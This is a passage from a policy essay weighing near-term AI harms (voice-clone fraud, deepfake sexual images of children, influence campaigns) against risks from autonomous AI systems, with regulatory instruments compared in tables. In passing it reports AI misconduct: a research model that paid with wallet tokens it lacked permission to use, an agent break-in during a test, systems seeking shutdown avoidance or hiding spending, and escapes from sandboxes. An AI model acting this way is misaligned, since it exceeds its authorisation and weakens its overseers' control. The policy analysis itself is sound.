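The agent law comes out 160 times better. The table shows what happens when one of the two fractions changes.

| Chance of the catastrophe | Share of the risk the law removes | Expected healthy years saved | Better law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 32 million | Agent law |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 3.2 million | Agent law |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 32,000 | Fraud law |
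| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 32,000 | Fraud law |
| 1 in 100 | None | 0 | Fraud law |

If the agent law removes 1% of the risk, the two laws tie when the chance of catastrophe is about 1 in 16,000. The agent law is still the better choice if the original estimate is ten times too high, but not if it is a thousand times too high. The share of risk removed affects the result as much as the probability does, but it gets far less discussion. It could even be negative, for example if the law drove development to less careful companies.

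The example counts only people alive today. Including future generations would put the agent law much further ahead, but it would also introduce the nearly infinite stakes that Müller and Spielkamp distrust.

### Thorstad's objection to the power-seeking argument

Thorstad, a philosopher, attacks the probability. He accepts that power is useful for many goals, but denies that the leading arguments show AI systems pursuing it to the point of catastrophe. Money would help with many of his own goals, he writes, and it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it. He also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He separates three claims:

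- *Goal Realization*: certain things, such as power, would increase the chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom's thesis infers Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization. An argument for existential risk needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is much stronger than either.

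One defence is that developers will build systems with the wrong goals. Thorstad replies that goals can be wrong without being dangerous, as with a system that gives slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea. The frightening examples involve systems that take an instruction absurdly literally. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone alive tumours so it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was by then far from the best, and it refused, explaining that the goal was to save lives. He concludes that language models understand morality and instructions too well to make that sort of mistake, and that the bucket and keys examples come from very simple systems.

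The conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence. MIRI argues that a system can pass this kind of ethics test without having the values it asks about. In the wallet case, the model reasoned about whether it had permission and then took the tokens anyway. That payment was wrong but very small, which fits Thorstad's stronger argument that no known example of a misdirected goal comes close to the degree that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires.

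Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. Thorstad examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They define an agent's power in a given position as, roughly, the value of the best it could do from there, averaged over all the goals it might have. They then count the goals for which keeping options open is better. In a simple example, an agent can switch itself off or enter one of two rooms, and it stays wherever it goes. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three outcomes. Being switched off gets the highest reward in two of them, so staying on is better in the other four. With nine rooms, being switched off gets the highest reward in only a tenth of the possible orders. Turner and colleagues infer that avoiding shutdown is better for most goals, and conjecture that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate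 resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad replies that a tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why a system trying to take over would be hard to stop, but not why it would try to take over. He then replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. By the same method of counting states, most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there. If they really would, engineers have an easy way to make them safe. If a clever agent would instead see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, then counting states is also a poor guide to how it would respond to shutdown.

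Thorstad's last reply is that agents do not get their values by shuffling. He prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. If blackmail, murder and many other crimes were added to his options, most ways of shuffling his values would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. His values came from his upbringing, just as an AI system's values come from its training.

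This is the strongest reply to the theorem, but it assumes that training works reasonably well, which MIRI disputes. The mathematics therefore cannot settle the matter for either side. Thorstad also asks his opponents to prove more than they need to. His main target is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that *some* badly directed systems will seek power over people, whereas Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of agents. If many companies build such systems, one sufficiently capable power-seeker could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

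### Who has to prove what

Thorstad claims to show that the leading arguments fail, but leaves open whether AI systems will seek power. He thinks the level of official concern about existential risk requires a correspondingly strong argument. Huw Price, who co-wrote *Nature and the Machines*, puts the burden of proof on the other side. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he observes that institutions assign this burden according to which mistake would be worse. Criminal courts make the prosecution prove its case because convicting an innocent person is so bad. He argues that when extinction is at stake, wrongly dismissing the risk is by far the worse mistake, so those who dismiss it must show that they are almost certainly right.

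Price suggests using commercial aviation as a standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in ten million has a serious accident. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could kill everybody. By that standard, Thorstad's doubts are not nearly strong enough to justify dismissing the risk.

But caution also has drawbacks. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, every year of delay would mean deaths that AI could have prevented. These deaths would be far fewer than eight billion but more certain, so the calculation should include them.

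A familiar objection to Price's principle is that it could justify any precaution at all. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, and it is close to Richards and colleagues' comparison with Pascal's wager. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable and says that in practice one has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He adds that it hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. Those probabilities are imprecise and contested, but he argues that risk managers always have to work with rough figures, since doing nothing is also a choice. The invented example gives him some support, because the agent law stayed ahead at a probability of 1 in 1,000, which is small but not absurd.

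However, Price's principle sets a low bar for taking a risk seriously, not for dealing with it first. He wants researchers and regulators to cover both short-term and long-term risks. His argument works well against the editors of *Nature*, who wanted people to stop talking about doomsday, but it doesn't show that the legislator with one free month should spend it on agents.

### Whether any policy would work

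The case for putting autonomous-system risks first is weakest on the other fraction in the calculation, the share of the risk that a policy removes. Scribner (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, reports that the available ways of preventing a catastrophe face "tremendous roadblocks". Koonin, in a working paper for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, names several. Inspectors would find it harder to verify compliance than under earlier agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses, countries would comply when it suited them, and AI's benefits would make restraint unpopular. He recommends that governments shape AI development instead of trying to prevent it, make society more resilient, and demand some transparency from whoever is in the lead.

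Supporters do have proposals. Amodei's September plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise get in the way.
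3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

In November he outlined legislation that would add requirements for risk assessment, testing and audits, and set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own development. Hinton wants companies to prove that an advanced model is safe before they release it, as drug makers must for a new medicine. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that he has also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

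MIRI wants a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, and its immediate priority is an "off switch". Governments would track specialised AI hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and settle in advance who can order a shutdown and how. MIRI thinks these arrangements would also help in smaller emergencies, such as bots spreading misinformation during an epidemic. Officials could rehearse a shutdown, which makes this proposal easier to test than most defences against extinction.

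The supporters disagree about how much any of this would achieve. Amodei says that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for anyone to use the extra time well. Studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, though he considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. MIRI thinks that solving the problem could take several generations of researchers, and that even a well-funded crash programme would probably fail to recognise the right solution. Amodei's plan removes a large share of the risk if he is right, but very little if MIRI is right, in which case the calculations in its favour resemble the bottom rows of the table.

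In September 2026, the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, gathered its scholars' views in *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* It treated the danger and the remedy as separate questions, which a person can answer differently. Tom Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, published that month, was concerned, as its title indicates, with who should make the rules. In Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), Elham Tabassi and Kyle Chan discussed competition with China and whether existential fears were overshadowing immediate threats.

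Brookings' 2025 article *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* welcomed policymakers' move away from existential risk at that year's Paris summit, since resources were limited, and advised them to spend most of their time on more urgent problems. But it also said it was crucial for them to understand the existential threat as AI approaches human abilities. The article came out before the incidents of 2026 and before Amodei decided it was time to slow down.

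## The case for one agenda covering both

The legislator with one free month would not have to choose if a single measure reduced both near-term harms and autonomous-system risks. Some people who favour a joint agenda think the two camps can back the same measures for different reasons. Others think near-term harms could build up into an existential catastrophe, so reducing them also reduces existential risk. Another argument is that society should get better at coping with AI failures, whatever their cause.

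### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow the idea of an *incompletely theorized agreement* from constitutional law. People reach such an agreement when they agree on what to do without settling why. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Its drafters held very different religious and political beliefs but could agree on a list of rights because they did not have to agree on where rights come from.

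Such an agreement suits a dispute that meets two conditions:

1. The disagreement is hard to resolve, because no decisive answer is likely soon or because people lack the time to reason it through.
2. Both sides face a practical problem that they urgently need to deal with.

The dispute over AI probably meets the first condition. Five years later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) still set out three views of AI's trajectory and told policymakers they must act under uncertainty. Stix and Maas admit that they assume the second, so someone who thinks AI policy can wait has no reason to put the dispute aside.

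They also assume that experts influence policy more when they act together, citing two historical cases. In 2003 two leading figures in nanotechnology, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, quarrelled in public, and the press caricatured their field. By contrast, the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few common policy goals, won over officials, and helped bring about the arms control treaty of 1972. These cases are suggestive, but the superpowers had their own reasons for signing that treaty. A more persuasive argument is that officials who watch experts fight may start treating them as rival interest groups.

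Stix and Maas propose four areas for agreement: norms for publishing risky research, military AI, disinformation, and tools that let authorities secretly shape what people see and believe. Someone worried about near-term harms wants to stop disinformation because it deceives voters now. Someone worried about advanced AI wants to stop it because a society that cannot tell true from false will handle a later crisis badly. Neither has to convert the other before they support the same bill. (Harassment, the harm in the Louisiana case, fits the four areas only loosely.)

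Stix and Maas describe three drawbacks of this approach. An agreement can break without warning, because nobody has examined what it depends on. It can also end a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. And it may be too vague to act on, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", when the two sides needed to agree on a certification scheme with named tests. They consider this last drawback the worst, since the two sides would have stopped arguing without gaining a policy.

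### How small harms could add up

A stronger claim is that the two groups of risks are causally connected. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The *decisive* hypothesis is that a superintelligent system causes it through an abrupt, large-scale event. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares the second to climate change, in which many minor emissions add up to a large total.

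Her argument uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A small disturbance, such as a trading error, sets off automated responses elsewhere. Each response can make the next larger, as when a failed power station overloads its neighbours. Past a threshold, the whole system changes state, and removing the original disturbance no longer helps.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which a catastrophe unfolds without a superintelligence planning it. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, household devices are easy to hack, and AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable. Years of disinformation have left people too divided and distrustful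 to restore order, and governments busy with crises at home cannot coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

If she is right, a deepfake harms more than its victim, because it also slightly reduces the trust a society needs in an emergency. A legislator comparing the two groups of risks should then count part of the existential risk on the near-term side.

One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before and humanity recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic showed that a crisis can spread very quickly, but the economies it disrupted largely recovered, so it supports only half of her reply.

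Measurement is another difficulty. Kasirzadeh wants monitoring systems that detect when accumulated harms are nearing a threshold, but she accepts that researchers don't yet know where the thresholds lie or how to calculate the combined risk. Until they know, nobody can say how much a given deepfake law would increase resilience.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. Real societies also push back, as when workers organise, voters change governments, and people abandon technologies they dislike. He makes the same criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route, with AI replacing people in work and decision-making until institutions no longer serve human interests. The criticism is a little harsh on Kasirzadeh, who allows for local recoveries,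 but her 2040 does contain a surprising amount of decline and very little politics. Jedlička's alternative is not especially comforting either, because he thinks the mere expectation of superhuman AI could provoke serious social conflict before anyone builds it.

The accumulative hypothesis also gives some near-term harms more weight than others. Kasirzadeh notes that not every social risk has existential implications, and her scenario includes only those that could affect whole systems. Large-scale disinformation and insecure power grids easily meet that standard, but fake nudes at one middle school do not. A legislature should deal with a 13-year-old victim's case even if it does not threaten civilization.

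Even Kasirzadeh proposes two sets of institutions. She thinks decisive risks need central control, including international monitoring of advanced AI, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, while accumulative risks need many bodies that each watch one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators look for threats to the whole banking system. She would combine the two in a single tiered framework, which would still need two budgets.

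### Resilience

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offers a different basis for a joint agenda. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They do not mean that AI is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

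Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades because the technology must pass through several stages, each with its own limit on speed. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and organisations decide to use the products, and use then spreads through the economy. A laboratory might improve a model in a few months while a hospital takes years to change how it works. Over those decades, they expect more and more of people's work to consist of controlling AI.

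They recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, and this could serve both agendas. For example, a bank that confirms every large transfer through a second channel stops both a fraudster using a cloned voice and an AI agent stealing money to fund itself. Fixing software flaws quickly also protects against both kinds of attacker. These defences don't depend on who is attacking or why, so the people paying for them don't have to agree on which attacker is the greater threat.

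In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience, which spreads defences across society, with non-proliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. They call non-proliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. They say governments neglect resilience because it requires them to get better at ordinary policymaking, and because it is easier to justify intervening in a few AI companies than in society at large.

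Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put this position on a chart. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks, such as regulation and organisational habits, that slow its effects. AI executives who expect a century of progress in a few years rate the potential highly and ignore the bottlenecks. The three writers are somewhat surprised that many of the industry's harshest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI's capabilities, do the same. People in the opposite corner treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. The "missing" quadrant is for those who take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

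Medicine is their main example. An enthusiast predicts that superintelligence will cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic answers that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the trials but ask whether testing could safely be made faster. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still regard alignment, the work of giving AI systems the right goals, as only one part of a broad set of defences, and resilience as the most neglected part.

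The obvious objection to a single agenda comes from forecasts of what AI will be able to do. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will make any list of things AI cannot do irrelevant. A bank that confirms requests through a second channel would get little protection against a system that can deceive everyone at both ends.

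Others reject the forecast but accept the recommendation. The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the idea of AI as a mere tool "deeply wrong", but accepts that the policy conclusions may be correct anyway, because the West cannot safely slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, recommends resilience as part of a strategy for competing with other countries. This is very close to the kind of agreement Stix and Maas had in mind. It also carries the risk they warned about, since "resilience" could mean training bank clerks or hardening military networks, and a legislature must decide which to fund.

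### Six instruments compared

Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that legislators can deal with both groups of risks through the same rules. Laws against present harms give legislators something to amend when new dangers appear. Fear of catastrophe brings money and political support from people who would not normally care about discrimination or privacy. They give the example of red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It can reveal toxic output, as well as how easily someone can manipulate the model and what dangerous information it contains.

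Red teaming is a favourable example, however. The table covers six instruments that legislators commonly consider.

| Instrument | How it reduces near-term harms | How it reduces autonomous-system risks |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Shows officials which scams and abuses are spreading | Shows which models broke their limits, and how |
| Outside audits | Check whether safeguards against abuse work | Check an agent's logs, permissions and containment |
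| Testing before release | Finds harmful output while the company can still fix it | Finds dangerous abilities, if the model behaves normally during tests |
| Liability | Makes careless companies compensate victims | Gives companies a reason to restrict their agents |
| Content labelling | Tells people that a picture or voice is synthetic | Hardly at all, except by identifying agents |
| Takedown duties | Limit how many people see an image or a lie | Not at all |

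Incident reporting helps with both, but the reports for each have to come from different sources. Only OpenAI could have reported the wallet payment, and only once it had noticed, so a duty to report such incidents has to include a duty to look for them. In the Louisiana case, the school and the sheriff knew far more than any AI developer. A register that accepted reports only from developers would miss most fraud and harassment.

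Outside audits may be the best candidate for a measure that serves both agendas. AlgorithmWatch could check election safeguards by questioning the models as any user can, but an auditor looking for unauthorised spending needs the company's internal records. An auditor with that access could do both jobs. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) name audits among the few measures that even hostile camps might support together.

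*Testing before release* works for misuse by the public, which begins at release, but it works less well for autonomous-system risks, which can arise earlier. An internal research model made the wallet payment, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late for both, so legislators would have to extend it to models that companies use internally.

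Liability works when a victim can prove who caused the damage. The owner of the wallet could in principle do this with OpenAI's logs, but someone who loses savings to a cloned voice may never learn which company's model produced it. The autonomous system left better evidence than the human criminal did, which reverses the usual contrast between the two groups.

Content labelling helps against deception but not much against harassment. An "AI-generated" label on the Louisiana pictures would have told the other pupils that they were fake, but the girls would still have been humiliated. Rules that make automated accounts identify themselves, which California already has, might help officials trace ordinary agents, but an agent that had escaped control could ignore them.

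Takedown duties reduce harm by removing copies before more people see them, so they depend on speed. Officials would need a separate power to make cloud companies shut down an agent that is acquiring money or computing power.

The claim that policy faces a false choice between near-term harms and autonomous-system risks therefore holds fairly well for rules about how companies build and supervise AI, but poorly for rules about what reaches the public. Tokson and colleagues accept that many uses of AI need specific rules. They see little reason to think that addressing one category of risk will impede work on another, but they offer no data, and in some cases the aims plainly conflict.

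### Where the aims conflict

The clearest conflict is over model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Once a company publishes them, anyone can run the model and remove its safeguards, and the company cannot withdraw them. People who fear a loss of control therefore want limits on publication. Tokson and colleagues argue that laws against immediate harms might deter open-source development, and they count this as a benefit. Richards and colleagues' worries about transparency and monopolies are reasons to allow publication.

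The conflict also divides people concerned with near-term harms. A researcher studying bias wants to examine the weights, but a victim of sexual deepfakes might prefer that nobody had published the weights, because a company cannot fix a model on someone else's laptop. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, which would make limits less useful to everyone. An incompletely theorized agreement cannot settle this question, because the two sides want opposite measures.

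Scarce staff cause a less visible conflict. Take an invented regulator with 20 investigators who each work 220 days a year, or 4,400 days in total. It receives 3,000 complaints about fake images, each taking a day to handle. That leaves 1,400 days, enough for four audits of frontier developers at 350 days each. If complaints rise to 4,400, no time is left for audits. A manager could ration the complaints instead, but they create more pressure than audits do because a person is waiting for each answer. After a spectacular incident involving an AI agent, the pressure might favor audits. Giving one agency both jobs still leaves a choice between them, and may only move that choice from the legislature to an office where fewer people can see it.

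Broad bills also carry a political risk. Suppose a bill has five parts, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of surviving opposition, and the whole bill fails if any part does. The bill then passes with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If the parts were separate bills, four of the five would pass on average. In 2024, California's governor could sign the deepfake bills and veto the one on catastrophic risks because they reached him separately.

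The arithmetic leaves out bargaining, though. A legislator who cares only about deepfakes may vote for a bill's audit requirements to get its deepfake provisions, and Tokson and colleagues expect a broad coalition to work this way. The European Union did pass its very broad AI Act. Breadth probably helps when each part of a bill attracts more supporters than opponents, but a sponsor cannot always know in advance whether it will.

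Even consumer protection can conflict with safety. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covers a September antitrust suit that accuses the companies of coordinating to slow AI development, which may have harmed their paying subscribers. Two months later, other plaintiffs sued several of the same companies for refusing to stop AI development.

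### A lawsuit that crosses the divide

The two camps have already formed coalitions. Stix and Maas point to the campaign to regulate military AI, in which activists and lawyers concerned with present harms worked for years alongside the Future of Life Institute. A recent lawsuit is another example.

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new frontier models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) describes the plaintiffs as online safety and consumer groups. They include Public Citizen, an old consumer organisation that campaigns on matters such as drug prices and workplace safety, and Heat Initiative, which works on children's safety online. The other two are the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI.

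The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which people ordinarily use against unlawful or misleading business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including letting AI systems improve themselves and developing superintelligence. They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems.

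Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". It also quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That warning also matters for liability, because a company cannot pay more than it and its insurers have, and beyond that point the threat of a larger bill no longer makes it more careful.

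Critics such as Gebru regard such warnings as advertising, but the plaintiffs treat them as admissions, and the suit may require a company to explain them under oath. The plaintiffs also list current incidents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Some of the quotations, such as an offhand remark from 2015, are weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

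The plaintiffs unite the two camps more in their membership and legal methods than in what they ask for. A freeze on new frontier models would do nothing about fake nudes made with existing tools. According to Swenson, the groups also told the court that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of advanced AI. That would be crowding out within the organisations. But private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property, so the groups had a legal reason to describe the diversion as a loss. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response.

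### Why both camps resist

Some people who put near-term harms first object to allying with people who worry about existential risk. Sætra and Danaher quote Emily Bender, who considers them "not natural allies" because they are powerful latecomers who ignore years of work by AI's critics. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further and link the fixation on existential risk to an ideology rooted in eugenics. Someone who believes this would think that sharing a platform with them, even to support a good bill, gives them respectability they don't deserve.

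There is also a more practical objection. Butterick (2026), a lawyer for plaintiffs in several copyright suits against AI companies, finds it plausible in *Big AI to humanity* that an AI system could hack its way out of a restricted environment, and says this is already happening. But he thinks the science-fiction scenarios built on this mostly express fear and do not lead to realistic policies. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, puts some of the blame on the critics, arguing that the political left has mocked and ignored AI when it should have engaged with it. A joint agenda would need many of those people.

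Sætra and Danaher suggest borrowing from ordinary risk management. A chemical company prepares both for a spill next week and for long-term changes that threaten its whole business, without treating either as a distraction from the other. It can tolerate each risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else, or end the activity that causes it. A critic could then accept that extinction is possible but argue for tolerating the risk for now, and the other side could at least answer that argument. Sætra and Danaher concede that this will not persuade people who see choosing which risks to discuss as a political act in itself. The comparison also fits legislatures less well than companies, because legislatures have no chief executive who can order two factions to cooperate.

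People who put autonomous-system risks first complain instead that a joint agenda would contain only what both camps can tolerate. None of the six instruments would prevent a company from building a superintelligence. MIRI, which wants a ban, would think a legislature that had passed reporting and audit rules had barely begun. This camp fears that legislators would think they had dealt with the problem and move on.

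The agreement between the two camps might break down over audits. Both could vote to let outside auditors into AI companies, and they might be equally pleased with the results for a year or two. But if an auditor then found a model that hides its spending, the legislature would have to decide whether she could halt its training. People who fear a loss of control would consider that power the purpose of the audit. Those who wanted audits to protect voters and victims of fraud would have little reason to use their influence to secure it.

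## What evidence there is for each kind of harm

The case for letting auditors halt a training run depends on how often AI models break their limits and how much damage follows. To judge whether those auditors would do more good in a fraud unit, policymakers also need to know how much of today's fraud AI makes possible. Victims and police supply much of the evidence on near-term harms, while the companies that build AI supply most of the evidence on autonomous-system risks. The fairest way to compare the two sets of evidence is to ask of each what somebody counted and how, how much harm resulted, and what the count leaves out.

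### Fraud

The FBI has collected reports of online crime for 25 years, and its report on 2025 was the first with a section on AI. According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), people filed 22,364 complaints that involved AI, with losses of $893 million out of $20.877 billion for all online crime. AI played some part in about 2 per cent of complaints and 4 per cent of losses. Most of the AI-related losses came from investment scams. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts the confirmed AI share of investment scam losses at $632 million out of $8.6 billion.

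The FBI identifies the AI cases in these figures from complainants' statements and the keywords in them, according to a statement quoted by Shadow AI Watch. The count therefore misses victims who sent money after hearing a cloned voice and never learned it was a clone. The FBI acknowledges that the true number could be higher.

Keywords can also pick up scams that didn't use AI. Someone who sells shares in an imaginary AI trading program may not have used any AI, but the victims' complaints will mention it. Investment scams make up about 70 per cent of the AI losses, so such cases could inflate the total considerably, though nobody can tell from the published figure by how much.

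To measure the harm from AI-assisted fraud, a legislator needs to know how much less people would have lost without AI. Even a perfect count of AI-assisted fraud would not show this, because some of the victims would have lost their money to an ordinary swindler. The FBI also has only one year of AI figures, which is not enough to establish a trend. Total losses rose 26 per cent in 2025, or by about $4.3 billion. Even if AI caused all $893 million of the losses in the FBI's count of AI-assisted fraud, nearly four-fifths of the rise needs another explanation, unless the FBI is missing most AI fraud.

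### Sexual images: counting pictures and counting people

Several organisations publish figures on AI-made sexual images of children. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* covers reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the American tipline for such material. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, counts the pictures and videos its analysts assess, and published its 2025 results in *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). UNICEF (2026), the United Nations children's agency, has figures from an 11-country study with two partners. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives the number of British children who reported such pictures of themselves.

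| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| NCMEC, 2025 | 1.5 million | Reports with any link to generative AI |
| NCMEC, 2025 | Over 7,000 | Reports of users making or possessing AI-made abuse images |
| IWF, 2025 | 8,029 | Realistic AI-made images and videos that analysts assessed |
| UNICEF, one year | At least 1.2 million | Children who said someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes |
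| CADE Project, first half of 2026 | 420 | Reports by British children who believed an image of them was fake |
| NCMEC, 2024 and 2025 | Over 275 | Direct victims whom somebody identified |

The largest figure for AI-related reports misled many people because companies tick the same box, "Generative AI", for several different things. Of the 485,000 reports from the first half of 2025, Amazon filed 380,000 after checking the data it used to train its models for copies of known abuse images. By its own account, none of the material it reported was AI-made, and it had set its scan so broadly that many of the matches were false alarms. In July 2025 the *New York Times* described the 485,000 reports as a flood of AI-made abuse images. The same misreading reached the press release for a Senate bill, as Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn recounts in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*.

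In all of 2025, Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports, and NCMEC could act on none of Amazon's. Only about 7,000 reports, or half of one per cent of the total, concerned users who had made or possessed AI-made abuse images. Another 30,000 concerned attempts to make such images from an uploaded file and a written prompt, 145,000 concerned other uses of AI on an existing abuse file, and 133,000 were too vague to classify. The number of reports about what users did therefore ranges from about 7,000 to roughly 315,000, depending on which of these categories are included.

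Other counts are probably too low. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 of the images and videos they received as AI-generated, while the companies had flagged just over 11,000. AI-generated images are also getting harder to recognise. The IWF's analysts used to notice a glossy look, but the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains that by 2025 many AI pictures looked like ordinary, badly lit photographs. Analysts presumably now record some of these as real. In 2025 they identified 4,586 AI-made images, or 1 per cent of all the abuse images they recorded.

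Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF found 6,310 such images in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of the previous year. At that pace, the annual total would nearly triple. But analysts find more images when they search harder, and one offender can generate hundreds of pictures of the same child. The IWF warns that its figures do not represent separate children.

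UNICEF's estimate of the number of people affected is more than 4,000 times NCMEC's. This is partly because it covers more countries, but mostly because it includes any child who knew what had happened and was willing to tell, whereas NCMEC's requires somebody to have found and identified the child. UNICEF's figure of 1.2 million must be a projection from a sample, with a corresponding margin of error. In some of the countries, it amounts to one child in 25. If that is even roughly right, only a tiny fraction of cases reach tiplines and analysts. The Louisiana case suggests a reason, since the boys shared their pictures on an app that deletes them.

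Evidence about adults is thinner. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach et al., 2024) reports a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, of whom 2.2 per cent said they had been victims. The survey predates the cheapest and most widely used tools. More recently, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026. Many of the women presumably appeared in more than one image, so the estimate does not show how many victims there were.

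Counts of pictures or people don't measure how severe the harm was. The girl in Louisiana lost ten weeks at her school, while another child in the same set of images may have lost none.

### An influence campaign with uneven reach

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts belonging to a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. It had also tried to trace what happened to the material they produced, which makes the case more useful as evidence than a count of fake posts.

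The Russian operators worked mainly in Latin America, where they wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation. They set up a fake research centre and hired local staff who apparently didn't know whom they worked for. They also used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

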